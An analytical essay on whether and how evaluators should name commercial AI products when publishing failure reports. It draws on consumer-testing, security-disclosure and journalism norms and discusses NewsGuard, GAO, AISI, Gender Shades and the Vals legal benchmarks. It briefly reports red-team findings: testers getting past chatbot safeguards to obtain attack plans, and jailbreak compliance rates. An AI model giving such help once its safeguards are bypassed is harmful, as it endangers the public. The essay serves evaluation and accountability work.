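# Publishing failures of named commercial AI products: norms and legal exposure

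## Who reports AI product failures, and the three traditions they draw on

A failure report is a published account, with evidence, of an AI product doing something wrong or performing worse than claimed. The vendor is the company that sells or offers the product. An evaluator is anyone outside that company who tests the product and may publish the result. Failure reports appear as academic papers, consumer rankings, security advisories and news stories. Most of the customs around them developed around older products, such as household appliances and office software.

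Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* is a fairly typical case. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation put 40 questions on money, law, health and travel to six AI tools, and its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Perplexity scored highest, at 71 per cent, and Meta AI lowest, at 55. ChatGPT, the most used tool in an accompanying survey, scored second lowest, at 64. One question included a deliberate mistake by asking how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit for this British tax-free savings account is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules. Which? published the method, the names, the scores and replies from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta supplied no comment and Perplexity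 did not respond.

Vendors also publish accounts of their products' faults, usually in a system card, a document released with a new model that gives the company's own safety test results. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that seven publish quantitative safety figures. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model now on offer is the one the company tested. For instance, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers' software connects to dated versions, and the card does not match those names to the versions. Vendors also choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) argues for outside research on the ground that companies should not "grade their own homework".

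A failure report names the product that failed. Some researchers instead test commercial products and anonymize them as "Model A" and "Model B", which can be enough when the finding concerns language models in general. But buyers can't act on the finding without knowing which product it concerns, and no vendor has to respond to it.

Evaluators come from several fields. University researchers tend to publish papers with the prompts and data attached. For *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, for example, experts put short, neutral prompts to the free versions of eight named chatbots in English and in local languages. Consumer groups test on behalf of buyers. Security researchers look for ways to make a product leak data or drop its safeguards, and journalists run their own tests or work from users' complaints and leaked documents. Commercial rating firms rank models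 for business customers, and government institutes test them for risks to the public. These groups also borrow from one another. When the consumer group Which? tested five tools on 15 money questions, it took part of its marking scheme from Stanford University's HELM evaluation framework. Most evaluators follow the practices of consumer testing, security disclosure or journalism, which differ most in when the vendor learns of a failure.

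### Consumer testing

ISO/IEC Guide 46, *Comparative testing of consumer products and related services* (2017), is the closest thing consumer testers have to a written code. The two international standards bodies issued the first edition in 1985 and confirmed the current one in 2022.

Under the guide, testers should first choose products that represent the market, or explain the limits of their selection. They should pick samples at random from those available to consumers and accept no special samples from the maker. In the United States, according to *Research & Testing*, Consumer Reports staff draw up the test protocol first, then shoppers, some of them anonymous, pay full retail price for every item. The organisation accepts no free samples and expects to spend more than $30 million a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services. Stiftung Warentest, a foundation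 that the German parliament set up in 1964, also buys products anonymously, uses services covertly and sends the goods to outside laboratories.

Every brand then goes through the same protocol. The tester sends the manufacturer its results, with a list of the characteristics tested and the methods used. If the manufacturer disagrees, it should promptly supply data showing that the results are wrong or exceptional, or that the method was unsuitable. If a result does look exceptional, the tester should take further samples. If the tester finds an unacceptable risk, it should notify the manufacturer and, where appropriate, the authorities and users, as soon as possible if the danger is imminent. The published report should state when the tester acquired the samples and ran the tests, and the tester should correct major factual errors at the earliest opportunity.

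Under this process, a manufacturer can change its score only by showing an error. Industry can have some influence earlier, because it fills six of the eighteen seats on Stiftung Warentest's advisory council, which can veto a planned project.

An annex to Guide 46 distinguishes comparative testing from market surveillance and quality control. Market surveillance checks whether a product meets a standard or a law, and gives a pass or a fail. Quality control measures how much units of the same model differ, so it requires many units. A comparative test often uses a single unit because the tester assumes that every unit falls within the maker's own quality limits, which is reasonable for a product like a kettle.

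### Security disclosure

Security researchers tell the vendor about a flaw before they tell the public. They do this because a flaw published without a remedy can help attackers more than users, according to CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such reports since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* calls this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure and describes it as gathering information from the people who find flaws, sharing it among those who need it, and disclosing the flaw and its remedy to the public.

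A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the vendor, or to a coordinator if several vendors are involved. The vendor confirms it and writes a patch. In CERT/CC's sequence, the researcher then tests the patch, the two sides exchange draft advisories, and both publish on an agreed date. The flaw receives an entry in the CVE List (a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) and a severity score in a US government database.

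CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a form of disclosure in which the researcher proposes a timeline at the start and may publish when it runs out if the vendor has not responded or the two cannot agree. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", a label CERT/CC finds too vague. After nearly three decades of this work, CERT/CC still saw no single right answer to many disclosure disputes, although most vendors and researchers in traditional computing had agreed to allow some time for a fix.

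### Journalism

A journalist's work on a product failure usually starts with a tip, a complaint or the reporter's own trial of the product. The reporter verifies the claim by repeating the test, obtaining documents or finding a second source, then puts the specific allegations to the vendor and asks for comment by a deadline the newsroom sets. Editors, and sometimes lawyers, review the text. The story runs when the editor judges it ready, with the vendor's answer or a note that it did not respond. The journalist does not have to give the vendor time to fix the product or run the same test on its competitors. The vendor's right of reply is a custom in most countries and a legal entitlement in some. Consumer groups have adopted it too. Which?, for example, printed the vendors' statements under the heading "Rights of Reply".

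| | Consumer testing | Security disclosure | Journalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | The tester, then each manufacturer for its own product | The vendor, or a coordinator | The newsroom, then the vendor when asked for comment |
| How long the vendor has | Time to check the results and object | Until a fix is ready or a deadline passes | Whatever the newsroom allows, often a few days or less |
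| What the vendor may change | Errors it can prove with data | The product itself, and its own advisory | Its own quoted reply, and errors it can point out |
| Who is named | Every brand in the test, good and bad | The vendor and the affected products | The vendor; sources may stay anonymous |
| What the public gets | Scores or a ranking, with the method | An advisory, usually with a patch | A story with particular cases and the vendor's answer |

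### Where AI products fit badly

Each of these methods assumes that a product behaves the same way for the tester, the vendor and the customer, but AI products often do not. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times from each of two countries, and collected 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question put different items first 32 per cent of the time. When two items came first almost equally often, eight repeats identified the more frequent one only about half the time. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports a test in which seven commercial models, each reached through two access routes, repeated assessments of documents. Only three combinations of model and route returned identical text for every prompt within a day. Identical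 text is a strict standard, since a reworded answer can carry the same verdict, but the result shows that testers cannot take consistency for granted.

This violates the single-unit assumption in Guide 46. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search, treats each answer as one draw from a distribution and recommends repeating every query. Overall results are more stable than individual answers. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on exam questions about a method of running software projects. Over five runs, each model's overall accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

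The Which? test lies between these cases. Its experts reviewed 228 answers, which works out at one per question for each tool (Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions). Because the advice was open-ended and no question was repeated, the one-point gap between Perplexity and AI Overviews may well be noise. The 16-point gap between Perplexity and Meta AI is much harder to explain that way. A news story is even easier to dispute, because it may rest on one bad answer. The vendor's press office can type in the same question, get a good answer and honestly deny the story.

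An AI product can also change after it is tested. For *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Facchini asked four models in September 2025 how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university, and tried to repeat the test a year later. By then, vendors had retired two of the models, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the access route Facchini had used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its overall pattern of preferences differed significantly when given identical prompts, although no single preference had changed enough to pass the strictest statistical test. The vendors' notice periods ranged from zero to six months. Facchini calls an audit result "a dated claim about a provider-controlled object". Guide 46's rule on dating tests therefore matters more for a chatbot than for a household appliance.

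Even a product's name can mislead. Abraham and Bucknall found that the label "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Seven vendors in their sample offer both a consumer chatbot and a service for software developers, and none discloses which dated version runs the chatbot. An evaluator who tests the developer service and reports on the chatbot may therefore have tested a different product. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), however, reports only 37 likely changes across 189 commercial access points checked every hour for more than four months, so most access points showed none. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and which users might expect to stay fixed.

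The vendor repairs the product on its own servers, so security researchers have no old copy to compare with the new one and learn much less from testing the patch. A journalist's request for comment creates a similar problem, because the vendor can correct the one answer in question before the story appears, and readers who try it will see nothing wrong.

Many AI failures have no patch. A security hole in conventional software is there until someone closes it, but a chatbot that gets one tax question in ten wrong has an error rate, and people can disagree about what rate counts as a flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) raises this problem of statistical thresholds, and adds that security specialists don't count bias or untrustworthy answers as vulnerabilities. Replacing the model may not help either. The preference for founders from elite universities appeared in all sixteen of Facchini's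 model runs, across old and new models, though its strength varied. Replying to Which? about misread web pages, Google said "we use those examples to improve our systems", but that may well correct the examples without fixing the general weakness.

Withholding a finding for the vendor's benefit does the public little good if no fix is coming. In 2022, *Securing AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that disclosures about machine-learning flaws mainly informed vendors and should do more to inform users. It can also be unclear who the vendor is, because dozens of products may contain the same model and its flaw. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* presents one response, FLARE-AI, a public form that can send a standardised report to model developers, CERT/CC and incident databases.

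### Four sources of legal exposure

An evaluator in any of these traditions can face a contract claim. Using an AI product normally means accepting its terms of service, and some terms forbid benchmarking or publishing results. Others forbid using the product to compete with the vendor, in language broad enough to cover testing. Abraham and Bucknall found at least one of these restrictions at six of the nine companies they examined. A vendor can sue for breach or, more simply, close the evaluator's account.

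Computer-access and copyright law can apply to the testing itself. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises unauthorised access to computers, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, researchers who wanted vendors to promise not to sue good-faith testers named both laws as risks and noted that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had already been used against security researchers.

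Defamation and product disparagement concern what the evaluator publishes. Defamation is a false statement of fact, published to others, that harms the reputation of a person or company. Product disparagement, also called trade libel or, in Britain, malicious falsehood, is a false statement about goods or services that causes financial loss. If untrue, "the company hid the fault" could lead to a defamation claim, and "the tool gets half of all tax questions wrong" could lead to a disparagement claim. A contract or access claim can succeed even if every detail of the report is accurate.

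## Deciding whether to name the vendor

An evaluator who has found a failure can report it in four main ways. Publishing a score beside each product's name exposes the vendor most. The evaluator can also name the products but label their results only as "Platform A" and "Platform B", publish a single average for the whole group, or tell the vendor privately and publish nothing.

Vendor names matter more to someone choosing between products when the products differ widely. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR story about a study of seven chatbots. Overall, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong, but Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered about the same number of questions, the other four were wrong only about 7 per cent of the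 time. The researchers' main conclusion was that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, which a voter could not have learned from the average alone.

Named scores also give vendors the most reason to fight back. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of what NPR published. A vendor can also stop sharing early versions of its models with the evaluator. Readers tend to treat any list of scores as a ranking, even when the differences are too small to matter.

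Using codes in place of product names avoids some of this. Readers can still see how far apart the products are, and the evaluator stays on better terms with the vendors. But if the evaluator lists the products and only some of them failed, readers will suspect the ones that passed too. Codes are also weak legal protection, since a vendor that readers can identify may be able to sue even if the text never names it.

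An average suits a claim about the industry as a whole, and it rests on more answers than any single product's score. In September 2026, for example, 48.2 per cent of 168 chatbot answers about elections cited partisan sites that look like local newspapers, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). That sample is large enough to show that the problem is common, but if the answers were spread evenly over the seven chatbots audited, each would have only 24, which is rather few for ranking them. However, an average gives the best and worst vendors the same publicity, so neither has much to gain by improving.

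A private report gives the vendor the exact prompts and answers, and makes the most sense when publication would help attackers. Private reporting can work. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources, says its testing for false claims cuts failures by two thirds or more. But NewsGuard sells that testing to AI companies, and its page includes no customer names or data to support the figure. Outsiders can't check whether a private report led to a fix, and people keep using the product without knowing about the fault.

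### NewsGuard's year of averages

NewsGuard has used three of these four methods in its monthly chatbot audits, which began in July 2024. For each audit, its analysts picked ten false claims spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways, for a total of 30 prompts per chatbot: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. NewsGuard listed the products it had tested but published only their combined results.

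NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains why it did not publish scores for individual chatbots. Every major chatbot had repeated false claims, and NewsGuard thought the causes were common to the industry: trouble with breaking news, reliance on unreliable sources and weak safeguards against misuse. It thought individual scores would draw attention to a "worst offender" and suggest that one company could solve the problem. NewsGuard compared this with social media, where it believed that shaming one company at a time had distracted people from a business model all the companies shared.

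NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, later gave another reason, to encourage the AI companies to collaborate. Those companies were also potential customers for NewsGuard's testing and its database of false claims. That doesn't make the published argument wrong, but an evaluator that hopes to sell to vendors has a motive for discretion that a consumer group like Which? lacks.

The policy had an early exception in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that quickly topped Apple's download chart. In *DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent ‘Fail Rate’*, Wang, Lin and Sadeghi (2025) tested it with the prompts that NewsGuard had used on ten Western rivals the month before. They named DeepSeek but kept the rivals' scores anonymous, saying they wanted to compare a new entrant with the industry. The rivals failed 62 per cent of the time on average. Tech.co's *DeepSeek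 Responses Inaccurate 83% of the Time, Experts Find* reports that the best of them failed only 30 per cent of the time.

This was hard on DeepSeek in two ways. First, it tied for tenth place out of eleven with a Western chatbot that the headline didn't name. Second, NewsGuard at that time counted a refusal to answer as a failure. DeepSeek repeated false claims in 30 per cent of its responses and gave non-answers in another 53 per cent. Readers could easily have taken "83 per cent" to mean that DeepSeek spread falsehoods most of the time.

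A few months later NewsGuard tried a compromise. The public could download an anonymised version of its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), while people who worked at AI companies could ask for the version with names. This let vendors, but not their customers, see how each company's chatbot performed.

### What the 35 per cent average hid

On 4 September 2025, NewsGuard published the August results with names. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) called this a break from its "standard practice" and said that, after a year of audits, it had enough data on each company to draw conclusions. Skibinski added that "the stakes have grown too high" for anonymity.

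The ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, which reproduces NewsGuard's text, gives scores for eight of them. Each chatbot answered 30 prompts, so the percentages can be converted into numbers of answers.

| Chatbot | Answers repeating a false claim | Out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10% | 3 |
| Gemini | 16.67% | 5 |
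| Copilot | 36.67% | 11 |
| Le Chat | 36.67% | 11 |
| ChatGPT | 40% | 12 |
| Meta AI | 40% | 12 |
| Perplexity | 46.67% | 14 |
| Pi | 56.67% | 17 |

Pi, made by Inflection, repeated false claims in 17 of 30 answers, more than five times as often as Claude, which did so in 3 of 30. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference. By a standard statistical formula, the results are consistent with true rates of roughly 39 to 73 per cent for Pi and 4 to 26 per cent for Claude. ChatGPT and Copilot, in the middle of the table, were only one answer apart, so chance could explain their order. The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges indicate, because three prompts about the same false claim are not independent tests.

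The average also did not show which products had changed. It rose from 18 to 35 per cent in a year, but Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Claude's rate stayed the same and Gemini's rose from 7 to 17 per cent. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024, but a year later it repeated almost half of them. A reader who saw only the average would have concluded that chatbots in general were getting worse, even though Claude's rate had not changed.

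Part of the rise came from chatbots answering news prompts they would previously have declined. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), they declined 31 per cent of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, because most could by then search the web. If refusals count as failures, as they did when NewsGuard named DeepSeek, the combined rate fell from 49 to 35 per cent. Either measure is defensible, but an evaluator who names products has to use the same one throughout, because switching can move a cautious chatbot from the bottom of the list to the top.

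NewsGuard's original argument was partly right. Even the best chatbot repeated three false claims, so the weakness was industry-wide. But results ranged from 10 to 57 per cent, so vendors' own choices mattered a great deal, and an average doesn't show that. A named result also applies only to one task at one time. Claude had the best score in this audit and one of the worst in the voting study that NPR reported fourteen months later. Both results can be right, since the questions were different and the models had probably changed.

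Naming the products made the story easier to report. Euronews (2025), for instance, went through the scores product by product. NewsGuard asked all ten companies for comment, but none replied, so naming them did not lead to a debate with the vendors.

### After the named audit

NewsGuard did not make named scores a regular feature of its public summaries. The audit became quarterly, and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) lists eleven products with one combined figure, "more than 28%". The page for the next audit, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), lists the same eleven and gives no figure. Readers must fill in a form to get either report.

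NewsGuard has named products in separate projects. In February 2026, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl asked three voice assistants to read out false claims for *Risky AI*. ChatGPT Voice did so 45 per cent of the time and Gemini Live 50 per cent, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time. An average would have been close to useless because it would have hidden the interesting result, that one product refused. NewsGuard seems to decide case by case whether to name products, and a vendor can't tell in advance whether the next audit will name it. NewsGuard has also come under pressure, including a demand for documents from the US Federal Trade Commission.

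### Four names and four letters

On 18 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy questions for the US Congress, released *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on covert tests of whether chatbots would help plan an attack. The report names ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in its opening lines but codes them as Platforms A to D in its table of results.

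GAO picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026. It randomly assigned each one a letter and one of two scenarios, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains. Two platforms received a scenario about explosives and two received one about the electrical grid. After GAO's testers got around the platforms' safeguards, all four produced plans that GAO judged feasible.

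Since all four products failed, the letters hid only which product produced which plan. Readers know that Claude and Grok, for example, both gave dangerous help, but they can't tell whether either suggested a location for a bomb. Vendors can't hint that they were the exception, and none is unfairly suspected of failing.

Coding the products by letter also suited the design of the test, because each product faced only one scenario and a named table would have invited comparisons between products that had done different tasks. GAO reports that the safeguards responded with refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but the letters hide which product did what, and a business choosing between the four might well want to know. The method would have been much less fair if one product had withstood the test, because the report would then have named it alongside three that failed.

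In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN tested ten leading chatbots on 18 scenarios about planning violence. Most were willing to help, according to Cueto in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, so some were not. Identifying the vendors only by letter would have denied credit to those whose chatbots refused and left their customers unsure how their chatbot had performed.

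### How other official and industry testers use names

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has published results both with and without naming the vendor. In its first public results, in May 2024, it gave five models colour names such as "Red" and "Purple" and did not identify their developers. All five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to bypass their safeguards. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart published joint tests of two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both companies had given the institutes access before release.

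The institute has since gone back to leaving models unnamed when it reports broader findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two unnamed models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but buyers can't learn from it whose safeguards improved. The institute relies on vendors' cooperation to test models before release, so it has more reason to be careful about naming them than an evaluator with an ordinary subscription does.

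The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has been much blunter about Chinese companies. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with named models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. Later that year, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

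CAISI works with American developers under voluntary agreements and has no such relationship with DeepSeek. The US government also treats Chinese AI as a competitor, and in its AI policy it specifically told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's numbers may be sound, but when a tester names mostly foreign products, the public will hear more about foreign failures, regardless of which products fail more. NewsGuard's treatment of DeepSeek had the same effect on a smaller scale.

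MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, began naming models as its method matured. Its trial safety benchmark in April 2024 covered more than a dozen models and identified them only by code. By December 2024 the full version, AILuminate, gave named models one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku received "very good", OpenAI's GPT-4o "good" and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, "poor". Anonymity makes sense while a test is still a draft, because a faulty question could harm a vendor unfairly. Once the test is final, broad grades are a sensible precaution because they avoid ranking models on one-point differences.

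### Whether naming improves products

The best-known evidence comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), for which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that classify a face as male or female. They used photographs they had collected of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They named all three companies and reported that each service misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

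Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the first study had not tested or named.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Same group, August 2018 | All faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
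| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions by the second test, and each had improved most on the group it had served worst. The two unnamed companies' products performed about as badly on darker-skinned women as the named companies' products had in the first test. This is what we would expect if naming companies leads them to fix their products.

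The table is still weak evidence that naming the companies caused the improvements. Amazon and Kairos have no scores from the first test, so nobody can say how their performance changed over the same period. There were only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. Microsoft might have released a better version anyway. Buolamwini and Gebru had also sent the companies their results before publication, so private notice may have prompted some of the work. I think outside testing probably led to improvements, but it is much less certain how much naming contributed.

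The researchers used the same photographs both times, which raises a further doubt, because by the second test the companies knew what kind of test to expect. *Saving Face* (Raji et al., 2020) warned that an audit may lead vendors to fix only the task and the groups it measures. A lower error rate on one set of politicians' portraits doesn't show that a service works better on other photographs, or at other tasks such as guessing age.

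Later events are even harder to trace to a published score. Amazon disputed the 2019 results when they appeared. In June 2020 it suspended police use of its face recognition service, but it did so during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when IBM and Microsoft also announced limits on theirs. In 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the features that inferred gender and age. By then its error rates on the original test had been low for years, so accuracy can hardly have been the only reason.

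NewsGuard's audits offer a more recent but rough comparison. The average rate of false claims was 35 per cent in the August 2025 audit that named the products, and a little over 28 per cent in January 2026. The drop is weak evidence of progress because the rate varies so much between audits. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a rate of 20 per cent, only a month before the August audit. Each audit uses new false claims, some harder to debunk than others, and the January audit included DeepSeek, which the August one did not.

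In August 2026 NewsGuard and NPR put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to popular chatbots and search engines. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", according to the headline of NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), but in some products the summaries above search results were less reliable. The questions were again different, so the results can't be compared with the named scores of a year earlier. A better test would follow each product's monthly scores before and after September 2025, and compare products the press singled out with those it mostly ignored.

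## Getting access: buying the product, borrowing a licence or accepting the vendor's invitation

An evaluator needs access to a product before naming it in a published test. Anyone can subscribe to a consumer chatbot, and models for software developers are nearly as easy to get. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), a ranking by a San Francisco testing company, covers 149 models. The leader in October 2026, Claude Fable 5, cost $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. At such prices an evaluator can test many models for a modest sum, and no vendor can withdraw its score. Buying access also satisfies the rule in ISO/IEC Guide 46 against special samples from the maker, but the buyer must accept the vendor's standard terms.

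Vendors sell many business tools only to institutions. Harvey, which makes an AI assistant for lawyers, had more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue in September 2026, according to Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026). That averages roughly $130,000 a year per customer. A small firm presumably pays much less than a global one, but few universities or newsrooms could afford several such tools for a single test, and a vendor can decline to sell.

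Some evaluators instead borrow the account of a law firm or university that already subscribes, which costs almost nothing and gives the vendor no say over the result. The evaluator can test only the products the host subscribes to, and the host risks its own contract. The vendor can also say afterwards that the evaluator used the wrong product or used it badly. Stanford University researchers who studied legal research tools in 2024 had neither the vendors' consent nor an official licence for the tests, according to Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores in first major industry GenAI benchmarking*.

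Finally, an evaluator can accept the vendor's invitation. The vendor opens an account, often free, and helps set up the test. This can give the evaluator access to products that no outsider could buy, including unreleased ones, but it lets the vendor set conditions. Two reports on legal AI show what can happen when one of those conditions is that the vendor may withdraw from the test.

### Vals AI's first legal report

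In February 2025 Vals AI published scores for four legal assistants: Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, vLex's Vincent AI, Vecflow's Oliver and Harvey's assistant. Law firms had supplied more than 500 questions covering seven tasks, along with reference answers. Independent lawyers answered the same questions without AI, to give a baseline.

Vals tested each product only with the vendor's explicit approval, and each vendor chose which tasks to enter. Vendors could withdraw from any task, or from the whole study, until publication. According to Legal IT Insider, they could do so after seeing their results, but Vals would make the withdrawal public. After the report was written, LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from all three tasks it had entered. Harvey and vLex each withdrew from one task.

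| Task | CoCounsel | Vincent AI | Harvey | Oliver | Lexis+ AI | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | 73.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 64.0% | Withdrew | 71.1% |
| Questions about documents | 89.6% | 72.7% | 94.8% | 74.0% | Withdrew | 70.1% |
| Summarising documents | 77.2% | 58.9% | 72.1% | 62.4% | Withdrew | 50.3% |
| Redlining (marking up contracts) | – | 53.6% | 65.0% | – | – | 79.7% |
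| Transcript analysis | – | 64.8% | 77.8% | – | – | 53.7% |
| Building a chronology | 78.0% | Withdrew | 80.2% | 66.9% | – | 80.2% |
| Research in EDGAR (US company filings) | – | – | Withdrew | 55.2% | – | 70.1% |

A dash marks a task the vendor did not enter. Vendors made 25 entries and withdrew five, so those five scores never appeared.

LexisNexis told Legal IT Insider that a major upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate". That may be true, but a score published with its test date would still have described the version customers had been using. Without the score, nobody can check whether the upgrade was the real reason for the withdrawal. Legal IT Insider expected readers to see the withdrawal as damning, "rightly or wrongly".

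Harvey's withdrawal attracted less notice, and making withdrawals public works only if people notice them. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* said that Harvey "stayed out of" the EDGAR task, and Legal IT Insider reported that it had opted into all the others. But Vals's table shows that Harvey entered the task and then withdrew.

Letting vendors choose their tasks can also mislead readers. Law360 credited CoCounsel with the highest average, 79.5 per cent across its four tasks. Harvey averaged 80.6 per cent on those same four tasks, but only 77.5 per cent across all six of its tasks, because it had also entered redlining. CoCounsel did not enter that task, and both products that did scored poorly.

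### How withdrawals raise an average

Suppose five products score 80, 75, 70, 50 and 45, an average of 64. If the vendors of the last two see their scores and withdraw, the published average rises to 75, although no product has improved. The gap between best and worst shrinks from 35 points to 10, so the products look more alike than they are. The three published scores are still correct, and a buyer choosing among those products loses nothing. But claims about the whole field become too favourable, and customers of the two missing products learn nothing about them.

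Withdrawals can also lead to more withdrawals. Once the two lowest scorers leave, the product with 70 falls from the middle of the table to the bottom, which gives its vendor a reason to leave too. Naming the vendors that left discourages this, because customers may assume the worst about them. It also lets readers roughly correct the average. If they assume that both missing products scored below 70, the lowest published score, the true average must be below 73.

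The averages in Vals's report exclude withdrawn products but include the lawyers. The "task average" of 62.7 per cent for EDGAR research therefore combines the lawyers' score with that of one product, Oliver. Harvey's missing score could have raised or lowered it. Vals also reported that the AI tools collectively beat the lawyers on four tasks, but Lexis+ AI had withdrawn from three of them. One more score would hardly have changed the conclusion for document summarisation, where every published product beat the lawyers by more than eight points. The claim was weak for data extraction even without the missing score, because the four products averaged slightly less than the lawyers and only two of them did better.

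### A legal research test without the market leaders

Vals had reserved legal research for a separate report, and LexisNexis had stayed in for that part. Legaltech Hub, Vals's partner in the study, said in *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms* that all five vendors would be included. Ambrogi (2025) reported in May that Vals had put out an open call because some other vendors complained that they had never heard of the first study.

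Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), published in October, included none of the five. It covered three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT. Vals put 200 questions to each product at least three times, and lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. The products scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, compared with 69 per cent for lawyers working without AI.

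Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in to Vals's benchmark and gave LawSites (2025) no reason. vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals named none of these companies in its section on participating vendors, so readers had to learn the details from the trade press. Vals wrote only that vendors who had signed up for legal research in the first study "chose not to be included" in the second.

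Large vendors have more to lose from such a test. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) suggests that a leading brand may not want to publish a score even one per cent behind a rival's. The test also included ChatGPT, whose 80 per cent accuracy matched the average of the three specialist products. A company selling an expensive research service gains little from a close comparison with a general chatbot. Some vendors also objected to the three months between testing and publication, but Artificial Lawyer points out that the delay affected every participant equally.

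The absent products might have scored higher or lower than those tested, so the direction of any bias is unknown. The result is still much less useful without them, because they are the products most lawyers use. Vendors with good results publicise them. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* cites CoCounsel's performance in the first study, and Alexi advertised its part in the second by pointing out that some competitors had opted out. By August 2026 Thomson Reuters was also reporting results from its own benchmark (Alexander, 2026, *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*).

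Vendors can also end invited access before an evaluation is finished. Late in the marking, Vals found that one question referred to the wrong jurisdiction. The vendors had already revoked its access, so Vals could not ask a corrected version and dropped the question.

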